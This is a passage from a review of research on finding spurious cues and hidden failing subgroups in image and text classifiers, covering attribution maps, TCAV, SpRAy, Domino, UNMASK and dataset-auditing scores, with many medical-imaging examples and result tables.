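The first row covers cases where the examiner knows the cue and looks at images that contain it. The maps of faulty networks matched the tag moderately or well, but hardly matched the blurred background. The result for blur is less certain because an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, under a different label, and the work doesn't explain the discrepancy.

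The second row is a bigger problem for attribution maps, because normal networks did not rely on the tag, yet their maps resembled the ideal tag map almost as closely as the faulty networks' maps did. For the input gradient on dog photographs, the normal networks scored higher (0.76) than the faulty ones (0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. One likely reason is that these maps partly reflect the image itself. *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to find shortcuts, cites studies in which maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Such maps may be showing edges in the picture, and a printed tag has very sharp edges.

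Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for false alarms in another way. After training a shape classifier, they added a bright pixel to the top left corner of test images from one class. The model could not have learned to link the pixel with that class, but several attribution methods shifted their scores towards the pixel. Part of those scores may reflect a real effect, because networks can react a little to features they have never seen. The paper's proposed repair reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average in artificial data.

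TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished the faulty networks from the normal ones. TCAV did not reveal the blur, even when they tested for it.

They also tried ranking the training images by how much each one influenced a given answer. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images had it for a faulty network than for a normal one. That helps an examiner who picks such a test image and notices what the top-ranked images share. But the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, a common check on these rankings, was also higher for faulty networks, so an examiner who relied on it would have trusted a faulty network more than a normal one.

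### When the examiner does not know the cue

In practice, the examiner often doesn't know that a cue exists and may see only images without it. The last row of the table represents this situation. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a faulty network's maps look like a normal network's, an examiner can't use them to detect the fault. They concluded that the attribution methods do not reveal unknown cues.

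The study's own figures don't support this argument for three of the four methods. For the tag, the maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak on the study's scale, so the maps did differ. Only guided backpropagation gave maps similar enough to fit the conclusion, and earlier research had found that methods of this type can be insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers.

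A better argument for the same conclusion is that an examiner usually has only one network, with no normal counterpart to compare it with. A difference between the two networks' maps therefore helps only if the faulty network's map looks wrong by itself. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to the cue, because networks trained from different random seeds may produce different maps. Comparing pairs of normal networks would have shown how much of the difference comes from the seeds, but none of the team's measures does this.

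The TCAV result has a similar weakness. When the examiners tested only medically relevant concepts, such as particular finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. This would be expected if TCAV reveals only the concepts people test, but a statistical test can also miss a real difference when there are few scores to compare.

Software can propose concepts automatically, which might remove the need to guess. One such program, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation methods, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

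### Whether people rejected the faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

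| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not reliably reject faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV users reliably rejected them, giving a median rating of 2, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation.

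This is more direct evidence than the similarity scores, because it measures what people did with the explanations. SmoothGrad and TCAV may still have made unwarned participants slightly suspicious of the faulty model. These participants rated it one point lower than the normal one when they saw either explanation, but gave both models a 4 when they saw none. Even so, a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from buying a system. The influential training images seem to have been no help, since every group shown them gave every model a 3.

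Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced engineers who could choose their own test images might do better. But the planted cue changed almost every prediction, whereas real cues are often weaker and harder to notice.

### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are very hard to interpret. They used artificial attribution maps to show that a reader could not tell a perfect method from a useless one by the scores alone. An ideal map, which marked the planted stripe perfectly, scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, while a map of pure noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown cues, the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise map scored 0.996.

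Their alternative replaces the human examiner with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and guesses whether it came from a faulty or a normal model. The score is how often the guess is right, so 0.5 means the explanation carries no usable information. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the remaining 30.

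The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two public collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a faulty model from a single attribution map, even when the image did not contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those maps. The maps of faulty and normal models had similarity scores of 0.81 to 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high. High similarity therefore did not make the maps useless, so this measure cannot settle whether attribution maps reveal unknown cues.

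The design also addresses the concern about random seeds, because the classifier was tested on models it had never seen and so could not have succeeded by memorising chance features of individual training runs. But it had learned from 70 faulty models with exactly the same planted cue, and a hospital that buys one X-ray system has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps contain information about the fault, at least for toy images, but not how to extract it without first knowing what kind of fault to plant.

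### A proven limit on common attribution methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The result holds for any reasonably flexible family of models, which includes neural networks.

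A model with a single input shows part of the reason. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires the input's score to be 1. Between those two inputs, the output might rise steadily, reach 1 early and stay there, or climb to 1.5 and then fall back to 1. A slight increase in the actual input would raise the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third, but the score is the same in all three.

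*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because it means only that a simple linear summary cannot describe a very complex model. The paper reports a bleaker theorem, in which attribution fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and argues for its own method, which scores groups of inputs together. The limit still matters here because people use integrated gradients and SHAP to look for spurious cues. The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. In the case reports, attribution maps did point investigators to the copyright tag on horse pictures and the side markers on chest X-rays.

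Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Adebayo's team sorted their networks this way, by adding a cue and counting the changed answers. The procedure works for a blur as well as a tag. An examiner who suspects a particular cue and can add it to images may have little need for an attribution map.

Examiners can't add some cues to an image or remove them, because nobody knows what they are. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could infer patients' race from X-rays, but the researchers could not identify the cues the models used. In such cases, an attribution map may highlight a region without showing what in it matters.

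### Grouping attribution maps

One way to find unsuspected cues is to look for patterns across many maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is the method that exposed the blue borders on aeroplane pictures. It computes an attribution map for every image and then measures how similar each pair of maps is. With maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ written as lists of numbers, a common choice is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

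which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls. SpRAy uses these similarities to place each image as a point in a space with few dimensions, so that images with similar maps lie close together. A person then looks at each cluster of points and decides whether it represents a sound rule or a shortcut.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small, very unbalanced datasets. Each dataset version below had 1,000 images, and the cue matched the label in 98% of them, so each of the two classes had only 10 images that broke the pattern. On the watermark data, the network scored 94% on held-out images but only 51% on a balanced test. The last column shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to the two rare groups belonged there.

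| Task | Planted cue | Correct images in the rare groups SpRAy found |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10, and 9 of 11 |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 6 of 30, and 7 of 12 |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour tint from the hospital | 8 of 11 in one class, no usable group in the other |

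SpRAy was dependable only for the simplest cue. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They already knew the cue, and they doubt that someone who did not could have obtained the same groups. The small number of exceptions probably made grouping harder, since ten varied photographs may not produce similar maps.

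Some of the failures were informative, though. In the tissue samples, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across them, which appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender had planted neither feature, and either could be a real shortcut that entered the data by accident. They didn't test whether the networks relied on these features, but an investigator looking for unknown faults would have wanted to see them.

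The same study includes counterfactual explanations, which are versions of an image with the smallest meaningful change that reverses the model's answer. If a bolder watermark changes the answer to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the network is using the watermark as a shortcut. An expert can label the altered image "not smiling", and developers can add it to the training data and retrain the network.

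This raised average accuracy across the groups from 51% to 80% on the watermark data and from 73% to 79% on the hair-colour data, without anyone labelling the cue in advance. It made no difference on a second version of the tissue data. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, which a developer whose training data had a real gap would not have. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

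### Using a network's mistakes to propose cues

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for unknown cues in the mistakes a network makes. They need only the trained network and a set of images with ordinary class labels. They cut the images into patches, record the activity each patch produces near the end of the network, and split this activity into about ten recurring patterns per class. Each pattern is a possible concept, which people can interpret by looking at the patches that activate it most.

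They then take each misclassified image and calculate a small change in the network's activity that would bring the answer closer to the correct one. The weights stay the same. Suppose the network missed a waterbird, and the correction switches on the pattern for "sea". Suppose also that it mistook a landbird for a waterbird, and the correction switches "sea" off. The network then seems to be using the sea as evidence for waterbirds. The score for a pattern is

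$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false}}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed images in which the correction switches the pattern on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{false}}$ is the reverse for images that the network wrongly put in the class. If the correction adds "sea" to 70% of missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of false ones, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a probable shortcut.

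They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The patterns with high scores mostly showed backgrounds. Removing these patterns from the network's activity raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random patterns left it at 43.7%. This is fairly strong evidence that the method had found something the network relied on. But the researchers chose the score threshold of 0.55 after comparing scores with the known backgrounds, so tuning may explain part of the success.

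The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. The flagged patterns correlated only slightly with gender and seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Removing them still raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that signs of gender are spread over too much of the face for small patches to capture.

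The method also works only if the network makes mistakes. A network that relied on grass would make none on the cow photographs described earlier, so an examiner would first need images from elsewhere.

### Proposing and testing cues in text

Attribution methods also give mixed results on text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes testing them with planted shortcuts in partly artificial text. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the paper found that a method's success depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

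Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do not use attribution but have a language model read unlabelled training examples and suggest superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". Each pattern is written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They then use statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a particular label, and repeat the tests on separate data to remove coincidences.

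A classifier may not use every pattern in the data, so UNMASK also tests the classifier. It first takes cases where the pattern is present but the label associated with it is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. If so, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and another checks the result. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the rewriting clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. In an audit, 94 of 100 rewritten examples kept their correct label.

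Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It selected ten patterns, including negative words as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. It confirmed nine of them as shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa, a related model.

Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten. Someone who audited only the dataset would have considered this pattern a serious danger. RoBERTa also didn't use three patterns that BERT relied on, although both were trained on the same data. A flaw in the data therefore doesn't prove that the model is flawed, and the same flaw can affect two models differently.

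In a control experiment on film reviews and similar texts, UNMASK found words that were strongly associated with positive or negative labels. It could test 13 of these words and confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are real evidence of an opinion. They ran this control on one model with one random seed.

They also used the confirmed patterns to correct the models. On a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 percentage points. In another dataset, of online comments, UNMASK recovered six of eight hand-labelled identity groups, missing only "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's final layer with groups based on UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy in the worst group from 59% to 72%, about as much as earlier researchers achieved with the hand-made labels.

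MNLI is not a fair test of whether UNMASK can find unknown cues, because researchers had described the dataset's main faults years earlier, and the training data of the language model that suggested the patterns probably included those descriptions. The online comments are a somewhat better test, although bias against identity groups is also a well-known problem in such data. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short program, which excludes most differences of style or topic. When several patterns occur together, it usually removes them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one of them.

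## Experiments that search for failing groups and audit datasets

An investigator can also look for data faults by examining a model's errors or the dataset itself, without explaining any of the model's decisions. This can reveal faults that nobody suspected, but a person still has to work out what the flagged cases or attributes mean.

### Three ways to measure hidden subgroups

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups that the labels in medical datasets hide. The paper also tested three ways of finding such subgroups.

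The most laborious way to find failing groups is to add finer labels to the test images. A radiologist did this for the Australian hip-fracture model that had passed Badgeley's test on matched patients. The model detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical. So the model performed worse on some subgroups even though it did not seem to depend on hospital routine. Finer labels can reveal only the subgroups that the person listing them thinks of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

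An auditor can instead look through the model's errors for something they have in common. This takes less work and may reveal a subgroup that nobody had listed. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is harder when the group is rare and contributes few errors.

Clustering partly automates the search for failing groups. Software groups the test images by the activity they produce inside the network, and a person then examines the groups with the most errors. This works only if the network's activity separates a failing subgroup from other cases.

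### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays has labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on this collection and found that many of the pneumothorax cases the network missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

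| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated with a drain, so treated cases dominated the average. The network did worst on untreated cases, where its help would matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

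A network that had learned to look for the drain would produce this pattern. But doctors often leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see, which could also explain it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the gap but could not separate the two explanations, because they did not edit the drains out of the images or retrain the network on different data.

Clustering would have helped here. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the pneumothoraces had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. Someone comparing images from the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

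Clustering did not help with a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". With finer labels, the model's AUC had been measured at 0.98 for images with metal hardware but 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. The clusters with many errors and those with few contained similar shares of both kinds of image. The original labels may explain some of the low score, since they marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal.

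### How Domino groups errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the search and added a step that describes each group in words. For photographs, Domino starts with CLIP, a separate network that learned from captioned images to turn a picture and its description into similar lists of numbers. Pictures with similar content therefore get similar lists.

Domino then sorts the examples into groups whose members resemble one another in content, correct label and model prediction. For each example, it calculates a score for every group $j$:

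$$\text{score}_j = P(S_j)\; P(z \mid S_j)\; P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the group's share of all examples, $z$ is the example's list of numbers, $y$ is its correct label and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. The other three factors measure how typical $z$, $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are of the group. Dividing a group's score by the sum of all the groups' scores gives the probability that the example belongs to that group. Domino alternates between assigning examples to groups and recalculating what is typical of each group, until the groups stabilize.

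Suppose there are two equally large groups, A and B, in which pneumothorax is equally common, and the network has labelled a patient with a pneumothorax as healthy. The patient's image fits A twice as well as B (0.2 against 0.1), but the network labels 10% of the patients in A as healthy and 80% of those in B. If $\gamma$ is 1, A scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and B scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the patient has an 80% chance of belonging to B. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the image counts, and that chance falls to a third. Raising $\gamma$ makes the errors within each group more uniform but the images less alike.

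Domino describes a group by averaging its members' lists and subtracting the average for the most common class, which leaves what sets the group apart. It then picks the closest match from thousands of candidate phrases. Domino needs only labelled examples and the model's predictions, so an outsider could use it on a commercial system without seeing the weights.

### How many planted groups Domino recovered

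Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they planted one of three faults: a group that made up only 1–10% of its class, a spurious cue, or a group with unusually many wrong labels. Some cases used trained networks. Others used simulated predictions, which made it unlikely that any other recognisable group had extra errors.

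Domino identified the planted group in 36% of cases, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In tests on trained networks, failure to find the planted group is hard to interpret because Domino may have found a different, real fault. But a developer who runs Domino and finds nothing learns little, partly because the failing group may be missing from the test data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give "a false sense of security" and recommend also testing on accurately labelled, representative data.

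For photographs, the top phrase named the group correctly in 35% of cases with a rare group, 41% with a spurious cue and 39% with wrong labels. Domino's grouping step was much better than earlier methods at finding rare and mislabelled groups, but a very simple method beat it on spurious cues. That method sorts the examples by correct label and prediction, so that all the false alarms form one group and all the misses another. An auditor searching for spurious cues might therefore do as well by looking through each kind of error separately.

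### Whether the groups led people to correct beliefs

A group of images is useful only if someone can tell what it represents. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform*, tested this with 15 computer-science students. The model detected objects in everyday photographs and had no deliberately planted faults. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where the model seemed to fail, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from random selections of the model's errors.

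The researchers then checked each description against other photographs that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
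| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a company that acted on the wrong ones would have collected data it didn't need.

Coherent groups were no more trustworthy than incoherent ones. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because users don't see the similar photographs that the model classified correctly. For example, suppose a model recognises 90% of stop signs, with or without snow. It will miss about 20 of 200 snowy signs, and a tool that groups errors may present those 20 together. A user who doesn't see the other 180 would reasonably conclude that the model fails in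 snow.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it on new examples, including ones the model gets right.

The researchers left 44 of the 180 descriptions out of this check because they could not find 15 matching photographs for each. Descriptions of rare groups were probably the most likely to be left out, and those are the groups an auditor most needs to find. Doctors looking at X-rays might also do better or worse than students looking at photographs of things like broccoli.

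### Domino on medical images

Hospitals usually check a model's performance by comparing groups in their records, such as men and women. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Domino would find groups with larger differences in performance. They removed the correct labels from Domino's grouping formula so a hospital could also use it on new patients without confirmed diagnoses.

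Researchers first planted two cues in chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and acted as if only the lines had been recorded. Comparing accuracy on X-rays with and without the lines missed the much larger differences caused by the tag. Domino, which was given no information about either cue, found groups whose accuracy reflected both.

The next test used 22,281 chest X-rays with no planted cue and a model trained to detect an enlarged heart. Domino found groups of images on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Sorting the images by each of the 20 recorded attributes revealed no group this weak. The groups Domino found didn't match the patients' age, sex or ethnicity either, so a hospital would have a set of images to examine but wouldn't know what they had in common.

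In photographs of skin lesions, Domino found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time, so the model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The method may have caused part of this low accuracy. Because Domino groups images by the model's predictions, one group may consist largely of lesions that the model calls malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so most of those calls will be wrong whatever the lesions look like. However, the skin groups tended to share visible features such as colour and size, which suggests that they were not purely a product of the predictions.

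### Inferring missing patient records

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start from named attributes, which avoids groups that nobody can describe. Their method, CAPRA, is for hospitals whose images arrive without details such as the patient's age or the image quality. It trains extra networks to infer these details from the images and compares the diagnostic model's errors across the inferred groups.

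The inferences can be overconfident, so CAPRA corrects them using a small set of images that have records. Roughly, it blends the network's probability with how often similar inferences were correct on those images. If the network gives a 90% probability that an image is of poor quality, but only 70% of such inferences were correct, an equal blend gives 80%. On photographs of the retina, records for 2–5% of the data were enough to get most of the benefit.

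Li and colleagues checked how well the inferred groups matched the recorded attribute on which the model's performance varied most. For comparison, they also grouped the images by appearance and by their attribution maps.

| Method | Retina | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Grouping by appearance | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
| Grouping by attribution maps | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |

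CAPRA was far better on two of the datasets but worst on the chest X-rays. It had an advantage because it had learned from records of the same attributes that the test used. The largest gap was by age in the retinal images and by the lesion's position on the body in the skin images, so a list of attributes that works for one kind of image may miss the main problem in another.

Developers can also use the inferred groups to retrain a model. Combined with five existing methods on the three datasets, CAPRA raised accuracy in the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons. Average performance across the diagnoses rose in 11 and fell in four, once from 89.5% to 81.0%. CAPRA fills in missing values for attributes that somebody chose in advance, so it would not have found the chest drains unless "chest drain" had been one of those attributes.

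### Scoring the attributes in a dataset

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed a method for examining a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for medical images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported in July 2026 that the journal npj Digital Medicine had published the work.

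The method gives each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the patient's age, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about the label $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute $A$ is known. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and an 80–20 split has 0.72 bits.

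Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The auditors train a network to predict the attribute and calculate how much its prediction $\hat{A}$ reveals about the true value among cases with the same label:

$$\text{detectability} = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y)$$

They adjust both scores for chance and for the number of categories, so that a perfect match scores 1. An attribute with no medical connection to the diagnosis is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

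ICT&health describes a collection of skin photographs from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly saw patients at high risk of cancer. Suppose each clinic supplied 100 photographs, and that 80 from the high-risk clinic and 20 from the other show malignant lesions. Half the lesions overall are malignant, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Within either clinic the split is 80–20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The clinic's utility is therefore 0.28.

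Now suppose the network can't distinguish the cameras but has learned to recognise cancer. It can predict the first clinic for every malignant lesion and the second for every benign one and be right 80% of the time, which makes the clinic look detectable. Among malignant lesions alone, though, its prediction is always the same and so gives no information about where a photograph came from. The detectability score is therefore correctly zero. If the network could recognise the cameras, its predictions would also differ among lesions with the same label, and the score would rise towards 1.

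Comparing cases with the same label can mislead when the input causes the label. Suppose wounds and disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, so the two appear connected. G-AUDIT omits this comparison for such data.

### Tests on planted and real attributes

Pavlak and colleagues tested the scores on 7,387 photographs of skin lesions. In one experiment, they invented an attribute that correlated with malignancy but did not affect the images. Networks still predicted the attribute much better than chance, while the detectability score correctly stayed near zero.

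The score also detected random noise too faint for people to see, but only above a certain strength. In another experiment, it detected planted marks in 32 of 36 combinations of mark and association with malignancy. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks. Among marks with equal utility, more detectable ones generally did more damage when the researchers reversed their association with the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the scores predict which planted cues a network will exploit.

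Drenkow and colleagues then ran the audit on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The images' original height and width were still detectable after the auditors resized them all to the same dimensions. The original dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, a senior researcher on the project, considers a model that has learned such cues and then receives smartphone photographs, taken without the clinic's camera or ruler.

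To estimate how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the researchers added a perfectly visible mark with that utility to images, trained models on them, and reversed the mark's association with cancer in the test. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a new hospital would rarely reverse a pattern completely.

The audit also covered the task of identifying language that stigmatises patients in 5,201 passages from medical notes. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex may still be relevant, because in these notes all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the children's-medicine patients were Black.

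In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model might learn that staff skip certain measurements for certain patients. The pneumonia records similarly contained zeros for normal heart rates. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate sign of severe illness. The scores can't distinguish legitimate signs from recording habits, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to medical experts.

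### What attribute scores can miss

The audit can't score an attribute that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically have detected known cases such as the chest drains, but it could have done so only if someone had already labelled the drains. The NIH collection had no such label until a radiologist found the problem and added one. Sometimes a recorded attribute gives a clue to an unrecorded one, as image height did for the camera, but that depends on luck.

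The scores are also a poor guide to which groups are underrepresented. Suppose a dataset contains 980 patients with light skin and 20 with dark skin, and half of each group have cancer. Skin colour then doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so its utility is zero, although 20 patients may be far too few to learn from. The zero for skin colour in the table is therefore not evidence that a model trained on ISIC 2019 would work equally well on all skin colours. An auditor needs to count the patients in each group as well as score the attributes, because a simple count would expose this gap.

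High scores don't prove that a model uses the attribute either. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a skin-disease model whose performance varied by age. Age was strongly linked to the label, and the model's internal activity contained information about age, but the tests did not show that this information was the main reason for the unequal performance. Other possible reasons include differences in how diseases look across groups and uneven label quality.

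Some automated checks also raise false alarms. Several methods in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, flagged a problem in every test on data that contained none. Its developers recommend relying on agreement between methods, but agreement is weak evidence of a problem if all the methods tend to flag one.

### What documentation reveals about missing groups

The easiest way to learn who is missing from a dataset is to read a description of it, if one exists. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for these descriptions in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet records why and how people collected the data, whether the examples are a representative sample of a larger population, which subpopulations the dataset identifies, and how large each one is. With a datasheet for the TIMIT recordings, a developer would have seen at once how few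 Black speakers they included.

A datasheet contains what its writers knew and chose to report. It could give the number of patients with a pneumothorax but omit how many had chest drains, because nobody had thought to count them. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) address this with a living review of medical-imaging datasets and the shortcuts and biases found in them. Researchers can keep updating the review, so later users can learn about faults found after a dataset's release.

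Buyers of commercial AI products depend on what the makers publish. A review in European Radiology examined how makers of radiology AI report results for demographic groups. Its lead author, Shannon Walston, describes a "systemic problem" in a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University (2026) and calls for thorough reporting and validation of commercial products.

Makers of large general-purpose models disclose little about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, scores these companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and companies. Companies were more secretive about training data than about most other subjects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored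 14. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do. However, the index measures openness, and a company could fully describe a dataset that leaves out the people its model will serve.

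## Experiments that trace errors back to training examples

Training-data attribution methods estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed a particular training example. The most reliable way to measure this is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of 20,000 examples would take 20,000 training runs, so researchers have developed methods that approximate the result with less computation. These can help an investigator find harmful examples in the data, but they cannot score examples that nobody collected.

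### How influence functions work

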